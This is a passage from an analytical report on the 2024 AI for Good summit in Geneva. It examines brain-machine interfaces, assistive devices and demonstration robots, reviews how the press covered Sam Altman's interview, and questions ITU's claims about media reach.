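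In Geneva, Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, said that Halo needed maintenance and was not ready for mass production. He planned to make it a separate company within six months, by the end of November 2024. Farinha's slides called it "an Unbabel spin-off" in February 2025, although she was still working for Unbabel. By September it was an independent start-up under Paulo Dimas, who had just left Unbabel, according to ECO News' *Sale of Unbabel for "relatively low value" resulted in "total loss"* (2025). The spin-off therefore probably happened later than Pedro had planned. Unbabel had been sold to the American company TransPerfect after customers' switch to cheaper AI translation cut its turnover by almost half in a year. In January 2026, Pracher's master's thesis, *Positioning halo for international impact*, set out plans for Halo to enter the Italian market. Oliveira had died by then,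 according to *PRR Projects*, an article by INESC-ID, one of Halo's research partners.

### The devices that read the brain

José del R. Millán, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, showed the clearest example of a BMI, a hand exoskeleton. It detects when the user intends to move their hand and moves it for them. It almost certainly used EEG, since an audience volunteer could try it without surgery.

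Millán's purpose is rehabilitation. After a stroke, a patient may still be able to intend a movement even though the signal no longer reaches the muscles. If the exoskeleton closes the hand just as the patient tries to close it, the patient feels the movement right after intending it. Repeating this may strengthen the connections that survived the stroke. Timing is essential because a device that moved the hand at random moments would not pair the feeling with the intention.

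Millán's group used a new method that avoids most of the calibration. Brain signals differ from person to person, so each user normally has to supply examples to train the decoder, the software that interprets the signals. The group instead starts newcomers on a decoder trained on one expert user. Millán said people could control the exoskeleton after two or three minutes. His student Satyam Kumar recalled in WNCG's *Jose Millan and Team Present Research at AI for Good Global Summit* (2024) that the volunteer, who had never used a BMI, succeeded within minutes.

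That is encouraging, but neither account gives the number of attempts or errors. If the decoder only had to distinguish "move" from "rest", random guessing would get at least eight out of ten right in about one in 18 sets of ten attempts. A stroke can also change the brain's signals, so a healthy volunteer's success doesn't show that an expert's decoder will work for patients. Kumar said visitors had suggested improvements to make before anyone used the system outside a laboratory.

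The French start-up Inclusive Brains combines brain waves with other signals, which by its own account can include movement, facial expressions and heartbeat. Its co-founder Paul Barbaste sent a tweet to President Emmanuel Macron from the summit without typing or speaking, and Macron replied with congratulations. Bustos Iliescu wrote that Barbaste had used "only the power of the mind". The Snapshot Report refers to "mental and physiological commands", which fits the company's account.

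The difference matters because facial muscles produce a much stronger signal than the brain, and Barbaste could have controlled the system largely with his face. The company could test this by switching off the EEG channels and measuring how much the accuracy dropped. ITU presented the tweet as a historic milestone. A user of Neuralink's brain implant had already sent one, as the other co-founder, Olivier Oullier, acknowledged a year later, but Barbaste did it without surgery. He was also one of the system's developers and had plenty of opportunity to practise.

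Shortly before the summit, Nathalie, a woman with cognitive and physical impairments, carried the Olympic torch in Marseille with a robotic arm. She controlled it through Prometheus, a system built by the start-up Inclusive Brains and the insurer Allianz Trade. She could not concentrate in the way an EEG-only system requires, so the developers let her combine brain waves, heartbeat and facial expressions. Digital Watch's *From brainwaves to breakthroughs* (2025) quotes Oullier as saying that lifting the arm was "not automatic, it takes time". Combining the signals was the right decision for Nathalie, but it makes "mind control" a poor name for the result. A few months later, a man named Pierre, who has no cognitive impairment, used an improved version in Versailles to hold the torch and wave to the crowd.

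Barbaste then used the system to finish a parliamentary amendment at the AI Action Summit in Paris. At the 2025 AI for Good summit, Oullier announced that the company would open-source its BMI code. Releasing the code could be more useful than another demonstration because it would let outside researchers test how much each signal contributes.

Andreas Forsland, chief executive of the American company Cognixion, presented the ONE Axon-R, a headset that overlays images on the wearer's surroundings and responds to what they pay attention to. An AI model of the wearer, which Forsland called a "digital twin", suggests things to say. Captions appear inside the headset, and other people can read the text from outside. The headset works with both overt attention, where the wearer looks at an option, and covert attention, where they attend to it without moving their eyes. Covert attention could help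 people who can no longer control their gaze and so cannot use an eye tracker or Halo's headband.

A common way to detect which option a person is attending to is to make each option flicker at a different rate. The brain's visual areas respond at the rate of the attended option, and EEG can detect this response. Bustos Iliescu does not say whether the Axon-R works this way.

Her article says the headset is for people in "vegetative states" and also says Cognixion had tested it with people who were locked in. A locked-in person is awake and aware, while doctors diagnose a vegetative state when they find no sign of awareness. Some patients with that diagnosis are in fact aware, but for those who are not, a digital twin that generates answers would be dangerous because relatives could mistake the software's words for the patient's. Before trusting such a conversation, a doctor would want to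 see the patient correctly answer questions with known answers far more often than chance. The article gives no results from Cognixion's tests. Forsland planned to release the Axon-R in autumn 2024.

### A joystick, a pair of glasses and a suitcase

Charlotte Fairbank, a wheelchair tennis player with complete paraplegia, walked in front of the reporters in an exoskeleton made by the French company Wandercraft. She steered it with a small hand-held joystick, and a motion sensor responded to her body movements, although ITU's invitation had listed the machine among the "mind-controlled robotic prosthetics". She could choose between speeds, and a "free" mode let her move enough to pick something up from the floor or reach above her head.

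Bustos Iliescu describes Fairbank as walking for the first time in 16 years during the demonstration. She had probably used the exoskeleton before, though, since she also spoke of better blood flow and bone density, and bone takes months to change. These benefits are self-reported. ITU's accounts omit her walking speed, the distance, and how much help she needed to get into the machine. For someone with working hands, a joystick may well be a better control than EEG, because it responds immediately and rarely registers the wrong command. A BMI would be more useful to someone who could not hold the joystick.

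The .lumen glasses, from a company founded by Cornel Amariei, use techniques from self-driving cars. The headset uses computer vision to identify obstacles and find a safe path, then pushes the wearer in the right direction with touch cues. It works without an internet connection or a pre-made map. Amariei said that one blind user had gone hiking on an unfamiliar trail nine months earlier, and another had gone shopping two years before. These are plausible first tests, but a buyer would need to know how often the glasses miss a kerb or a low branch, and whether users still carry a cane.

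ITU gave inconsistent figures for how many people might need the glasses. Bustos Iliescu put the number of visually impaired people at over 3 million, the Snapshot Report at over 330 million, and ITU's September 2024 article on .lumen at over 2 billion. The smallest figure is probably a misprint, and the largest must include many people who only need ordinary spectacles. Amariei's argument still holds, because guide dogs are too few and too expensive to train for even a small part of the 330 million. He expected the glasses to go on sale early in 2025. Like Forsland's date for the Axon-R, this was a company forecast, and ITU's 2024 accounts do not show whether either product arrived on time.

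Chieko Asakawa, a computer scientist at IBM who lost her sight at 14, showed a suitcase that guides its owner. It contains a camera, other sensors and a computer that analyses the images to avoid obstacles. Sensors in the handle detect her grip, and the suitcase stops when she lets go so that it doesn't roll into traffic. Asakawa's team made it look like ordinary luggage partly so that users would not stand out, though a suitcase seems much better suited to airports than to stairs. Bustos Iliescu reports that test users liked it and that it was ready for large-scale experiments, but gives no numbers.

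### Who gets the data, and who gets the devices

ITU raised the ethical questions before the summit opened. In *Will brain-machine interfaces transform neurology?*, Martinez Roura asked what BMIs might do to privacy, personal identity and freedom of thought. Daniel Rubin, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, replied that the interfaces are tools that people develop to help others, and that the usual principles of medical research should guide them. Those principles work best in hospitals and universities, where ethics boards can enforce them, but some of the products at the summit were for ordinary consumers.

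The American company Neurable makes headphones that track attention with EEG. At a separate session on neurotechnology, its chief executive, Ramses Alcaide, showed a line that fell when he was distracted and rose when he concentrated on some numbers. Neurable had collected data from nearly 7,000 people, according to ITU's *Exploring Frontiers in Neurotechnology and Brain Health*. Employers might also want to see workers' attention data. On the same panel, Tracy Brandmeyer of BrainMind, an organisation that supports neurotechnology start-ups, said that protecting brain data was "absolutely central" to the industry's growth. She proposed helping companies build ethics into their products from the start, though this approach still relies on the companies to do so.

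Pedro had given a more specific answer in 2023, when he said that with Halo "the person has to want to use it" (nft now's *Unbabel Debuts Wearable AI for Thought-Based Communication*). This is an advantage of a deliberate muscle signal. He was less fair to Neuralink when he described its implant as measuring "subconscious interactions". Its first user chose to have the surgery and deliberately uses the implant to write emails and play games. The worry about unintended disclosure applies better to monitoring. Oullier told the 2025 summit that his technology could detect stress in surgeons who did not feel stressed. That could prevent a mistake in a long operation, but it also reveals something the surgeon had not decided to tell anyone.

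Halo raises a different privacy problem because a later version listens to the conversation around the user, and its persona stores what relatives have said about that person. Friends and family may not have agreed to be included in these records. A device that collects no brain data can therefore hold more intimate information than an EEG headset, and rules that cover only brain data would not apply to it.

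In July 2025 Inclusive Brains and its partners launched Brainwaves for Inclusion, a campaign asking people to donate brain recordings, which developers need to train better BMIs. Combs reports in *Donating brainwaves data could help millions with disabilities regain autonomy, group says* that donors would keep control of their data and could refuse to let particular projects use it, and that the organisers would anonymise the recordings. But to remove one donor's recordings from a project, someone has to keep a record of which ones are theirs, so the data cannot be fully anonymous to everyone. Oullier also wanted the database to be open, but donors could not withdraw recordings that others had already copied. A controlled archive that researchers apply to use would protect donors better, though it would be less open.

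Martinez Roura conceded that BMIs were inaccessible to most of the world. María López, who runs the Spanish company Bitbrain, argued for cheaper EEG devices that poorer countries could use, and demonstrated a headband intended to simplify brain monitoring. Rubin hoped that the UN and other agencies would help. Neither López nor Rubin gave a price or a budget. Farinha's slides list a provisional price of €100 a month for Halo and include market estimates only for the European Union and the United States.

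## The robots on show and how the press covered the summit

Robot footballers from Nomadz, a student team at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, greeted Doreen Bogdan-Martin at the conference centre on the opening morning. The news agency Reuters opened its report with them. ITU had announced more than 90 demonstrations for the exhibition floor, and the robots among them varied widely in how much they did on their own.

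### The football team

The players were Nao robots, humanoids a little under 60 centimetres tall, on a miniature artificial pitch. They kicked, passed and tracked the ball using their sensors, according to Rappler's *Robots play soccer at Geneva AI showcase* (2024), a reprint of the Reuters story. According to a Reuters photo caption (2024), INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, had helped to program them. Nomadz played in RoboCup, the yearly robot football tournament, in a league where every team uses the same model of robot and nobody steers it during a match, so the teams compete on software.

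Quek, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *NomadZ Call For Participation 2026* that the Nao was limited by its lack of an onboard graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs large neural networks quickly. The team therefore relied mostly on hand-tuned rules to interpret camera images and used small learned models for a few tasks. The robot worked out its position from the geometry of the markings on the pitch.

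To find the ball, a robot has to turn a position in the image into a position on the ground. In the simplest method, it uses the height of its camera, *h*, and the angle *α* at which it sees the ball below the horizontal:

distance = h / tan α

With the camera half a metre up, a ball seen at 14 degrees below horizontal is 2 metres away. If a worn joint tilts the camera by one degree, the distance estimate is off by about 16 centimetres, enough to make the robot miss a kick. At 4 metres, the error is well over half a metre. Nomadz had problems with worn joints and with cameras that read out an image row by row, which distorts the image when the robot moves.

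The robot selected its next action using a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the program runs through repeatedly. A simple tree might have the robot turn its head if the ball is out of sight, walk towards the ball if it is far away, pass if a teammate is free, and otherwise shoot. Programmers can see exactly why the robot acted as it did, but it can only use tactics that someone has written down. Members of the team had also worked on learned teamwork, but the Nao's computer was too weak to run the more ambitious methods.

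The robots were autonomous in that they sensed and acted without a person steering them, but most of their "intelligence" was ordinary programming. Jan-Nico Zaech, the project's scientific supervisor, told Reuters that the project gave students experience with a complete robot and a way to test algorithms that could later run in the real world.

Emilio Palma, a student on the team, told Jefford (2024), of the news site Geneva Solutions, that robot football matters beyond the game because a robot that mastered it would have human-level motor skills. He added that winning teams share their code so that others can build on it. Until 2023, Nomadz itself competed with software derived from a 2013 release by another team, B-Human.

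By early 2026 Nomadz was moving to a larger humanoid, the Booster K1, which has a graphics processor and can run neural networks that recognise objects. Quek and colleagues did not yet have the robot and were still training a simulated version, by trial and error, to run, kick, keep goal and get up after a fall.

### A dog, a salamander and a talking head

Xiaomi's CyberDog 2, a four-legged robot that looks like a Doberman, could walk, bark, do a backflip and reply when spoken to. Jefford put its price in China at around $1,500 and doubted that it would replace a real dog. The backflip needs very little decision-making, although it looks like the most advanced of these tricks. Typically a person gives the command, the motors run a prepared or learned sequence, and sensors help correct the landing. Walking across a crowded hall without bumping into anyone would be a better test of autonomy.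 UNOG Newsroom filmed a robot dog walking on the conference floor but did not note whether anyone was steering it.

Reuters also saw bionic cats and dogs built as companions. These were probably Elephant Robotics' MetaCat and MetaDog, which respond to touch and voice. ITU's *Exploring the role of socially-assistive robots in education, companionship, and care* (2024), a preview of the exhibition, said the robots could "potentially" relieve loneliness but cited no study of either product.

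The amphibious robots of Auke Ijspeert, a professor at EPFL, had a firmer scientific purpose. His laboratory builds machines that move like animals in order to find out how animals move. One resembles a salamander and can switch between walking and swimming in response to a simple signal. It imitates central pattern generators, circuits in the spinal cord that produce a rhythm without detailed instructions from the brain. Roboticists often model such a circuit as a chain of oscillators, one for each body segment. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the positions of two neighbouring segments in their cycles, the second one follows a rule such as:

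rate of change of θ₂ = 2πf + w × sin(θ₁ − θ₂ − φ)

Here *f* is the basic frequency, *w* is the strength of the connection and φ is the delay the designer wants between the segments. If the second segment falls too far behind, the sine term becomes positive and speeds it up, and if the segment gets ahead, the term slows it down. Repeating this along the body produces a wave from head to tail, and the brain or an operator only has to set the pace.

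Ijspeert's group also built a robot of *Orobates*, an extinct animal, and concluded from trying different gaits that the animal may have moved much like a modern reptile. Ijspeert told the summit that swimming robots could track pollution without propellers, which churn up water and can injure people, and that prototypes were already for sale. He said it would be nice to give rescue teams such robots, but "we are not there yet" (Pizzuto, in *From Research to Rescue*). Waterproofing and motors were among the remaining problems.

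Desdemona, a purple-haired humanoid robot, mostly talked. UN News interviewed it about deepfakes at a booth run by the AI company SingularityNET and YAYA Labs. Robots like this usually transcribe a question, get an answer from a language model or a set of prepared lines, and speak it in a synthetic voice while motors move the face. UN News does not report which method Desdemona used. A photograph shows people at a laptop beside it, but it is unclear whether they were typing its answers or doing something else, such as checking the battery.

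The UN News story quotes the robot as saying, "I can play a crucial role in detecting and preventing deepfakes." This is very probably a transcription error. The list of clips that UNOG Newsroom published with the video has "AI can play a crucial role", which is a general remark about AI. The UN News story makes the same error when it quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the misinformation researcher, as saying that "I could be part of engaging in all of those methods" of spreading falsehoods, where the list of clips has "AI".

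An article on the UNOG Newsroom page relied on the misprinted quote and suggested that Desdemona could be a "tireless misinformation-busting partner for the UN". Even a correctly transcribed promise would not be evidence that the robot could detect a deepfake. Testing that would require showing it a mixture of real and fake videos and counting its mistakes.

### What the news agencies led with

Reuters opened with the football match and with androids that answered trivia questions and "took jabs at human ignorance". It then quoted ITU's Tomas Lamanauskas on everyday uses of AI such as flood forecasting, farming and health. The short, cheerful story quoted only Lamanauskas and Zaech, who both had something to show, and did not cover the arguments on stage.

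Agence France-Presse (AFP) led with Bogdan-Martin's opening speech, in which she said that humanity was in "a race against time". Its report, which The Star carried, also covered the dangers of AI, including Tristan Harris's warning about companies racing for dominance. The two agencies' stories had little in common, but Gulf Times printed them as one article, joining the robot story to AFP's with the word "meanwhile".

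The Associated Press published two stories. The first, *UN chief cites the promise and perils of dizzying new technology*, led with a video message from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. He said AI could bring education and health care to remote areas and increase crop yields, but only if it reduced bias and misinformation "instead of aggravating them". The second, more newsworthy story came after Sam Altman spoke by video link.

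### How the press received Altman

The Associated Press's *OpenAI's Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit* (2024) was the most critical of the agency reports. The two leaders of OpenAI's long-term AI safety team had recently left, and one of them, Jan Leike, had said that safety was taking "a backseat to shiny products". The actress Scarlett Johansson had refused to lend OpenAI her voice and later complained that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers.

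Altman told his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, that ChatGPT's Sky voice wasn't Scarlett Johansson's and wasn't supposed to be. Thompson didn't pursue the matter, but he did press Altman about an idea for a governance board. When he asked Altman to "say a little bit more", the audience laughed and Altman didn't answer. Thompson also raised criticism from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman disagreed with her recollection but declined to go through it point by point.

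*The Atlantic*, the interviewer's employer, had signed a content and product deal with OpenAI the day before. AP mentioned this and disclosed that OpenAI had also licensed part of AP's own text archive. Both organisations therefore had business with the interviewee's company, though neither deal shows that anyone softened a question, and AP's story was hardly flattering.

AFP portrayed Altman differently, as someone who acknowledged dangers and expected some change to "the social contract". It also reported that he considered cybersecurity the biggest current concern. He was less definite in Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*, where he said he didn't know whether cybersecurity would be the first serious harm but wanted to call particular attention to it. Thompson then asked how important it was to make the next model better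 at languages such as Swahili. AP and AFP both left out this question, which was much closer to the summit's stated purpose than the Johansson affair.

Asked how OpenAI's models work, Altman said, "We certainly have not solved interpretability", meaning that researchers can't yet explain how a model reaches its decisions. The Philippine site Inquirer.net, following a report in the *Observer*, ran the headline *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works*. That overstates his remark, because OpenAI's engineers know how they built and trained the model. Still, the gap Altman conceded is serious for a company that asks people to trust its safety work.

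### Geneva's own press

The local coverage mixed enthusiasm with unease. Jefford wrote that the "cavernous bunker" of the conference centre had become the "illusion of a utopian world". Her newsletter's photo tour included the footballers, the CyberDog and a bright yellow portable server, made by Beekee, that aid groups use to bring courses to places without an internet connection. The server was already in use in more than 30 countries, a stronger record than most of the robots had.

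The same newsletter pointed readers to an interview with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) about AI on the battlefield, a subject that the agencies' summit stories didn't cover. In SWI swissinfo.ch's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), an interview on the sidelines of the summit, ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds defined autonomous weapons as systems that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC wanted a treaty by 2026 that would ban those with unpredictable effects and those aimed directly at people, and strictly limit the rest.

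When asked whether AI could make war more humane, Hinds replied that people had made similar claims about chemical weapons and drones. She accepted that software might help a commander, for example by showing where civilians live, provided the commander understood the gaps in the data. She was optimistic that governments could agree on a treaty in time, because a clear majority of states already favoured legally binding rules.

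UN News belongs to the same UN system as the summit's organisers. On the first day, it said the robots, though entertaining, were "not the highlight of the summit". But by the end of the week, it quoted one of them, Desdemona, on deepfakes before it quoted Chowdhury, who works on the problem. The story was still more than publicity, because it included Chowdhury's objection that detection is only part of the solution.

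### A sceptical visitor and the organisers' case

Melissa Heikkilä covered the summit for *MIT Technology Review*. She liked the global range of the speakers, a strength given that American companies and researchers dominate so much discussion of AI. But she left unconvinced that AI would do much to advance the UN's goals. She wanted to hear more about AI's energy use, transparency, and content moderators, who review violent or abusive material so that others don't have to see it.

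Her complaint was partly about what counts as "good". A summit can show an AI tool that helps farmers without mentioning the electricity it uses or the badly paid workers who cleaned its training data. A fair assessment would weigh the electricity use and low pay against the benefit, but nobody can do that unless companies disclose them.

The organisers' case rests mainly on what AI could do. ITU's Snapshot Report lists better diagnosis, tracking of deforestation, precision farming, personal tuition and higher productivity, each matched to one of the SDGs. It also counts nearly 400 AI projects across the UN system, twice as many as a year earlier. According to ITU's presentation for the 2025 summit, 90% of attendees rated the 2024 event excellent or very good. The examples are plausible, but neither the number of projects nor the attendees' ratings show that AI has reduced hunger or disease.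 Before-and-after figures from even a few of those projects would make Heikkilä's doubt easier to answer.

ITU wrote in its own sales brochure that AI can help with 134 of the SDG targets but can also "inhibit" 59. There are 169 targets in all, so at least 24 must be on both lists. AI might, for instance, make a power grid more efficient while adding to the demand for power. The Snapshot Report repeats the figure of 134 but leaves out the 59.

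It does raise some of the problems. Its 18 open questions include how to manage AI's environmental footprint, and others deal with bias, privacy and the gap between rich and poor countries. None is about the working conditions of moderators, so Heikkilä's criticism is correct on that point.

### Two billion people reached?

ITU claims a "cumulative media reach" of more than 2 billion for the 2024 summit. If that figure counted individual people, it would be about a quarter of the world's population, or more than a third of everyone with internet access.

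Publicists usually calculate reach by adding up the potential audience of every outlet that runs a story:

cumulative reach = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

Each *A* is the outlet's whole audience, such as everyone who visits a news site in a month, whether or not they open the article. Suppose five sites with 10 million monthly visitors each reprint the same story, and 3,000 people read it on each. The reach is 50 million, but at most 15,000 people have read the story, and fewer if some read it on more than one site. ITU does not explain how it calculated its figure of 2 billion. That figure averages about 1.25 million for each of the "1,600+ media stories & mentions" ITU reports, which is believable as the average audience of a news outlet but not as the readership of a short article about robot football.

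Reprints quickly inflate a count of press stories. The Reuters story also ran in a small American paper, the *Lincoln Daily News*, on the Pakistani site Dunya News as *Robots play soccer at Geneva*, and in Indonesian on CNBC Indonesia as *Aksi robot canggih di konferensi AI sedunia di Swiss* (2024). An American broadcaster's site cut Keaten and Chan's AP report, *OpenAI's Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit*, to a single paragraph. The short version kept the charge that Altman had fended off thorny questions and left out all his answers, but it would still count as a separate story.

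Some of the coverage was the organisers' own text. Allnews (2024), a Swiss financial site, and ITEdgeNews (2024), an African technology site, both ran ITU's advance announcement almost word for word, and the *Manila Times* reprinted the UN News story about Desdemona. ITU's list of media coverage also includes more than 350 stories by its own news service. If these are among the 1,600, ITU wrote over a fifth of the total.

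A simpler reason to disregard the figure for 2024 is that ITU had already printed the same 2 billion, 1,600 stories and 350 ITU articles in the brochure it used to sell sponsorships before the summit. The number therefore can't be a measurement of the 2024 event. Another slide in the brochure gives the reach as 3 billion, and the Snapshot Report, which ITU published after the summit, gives no media reach. The presentation's count of 73 accredited media is much smaller, but it at least refers to the 2024 summit.
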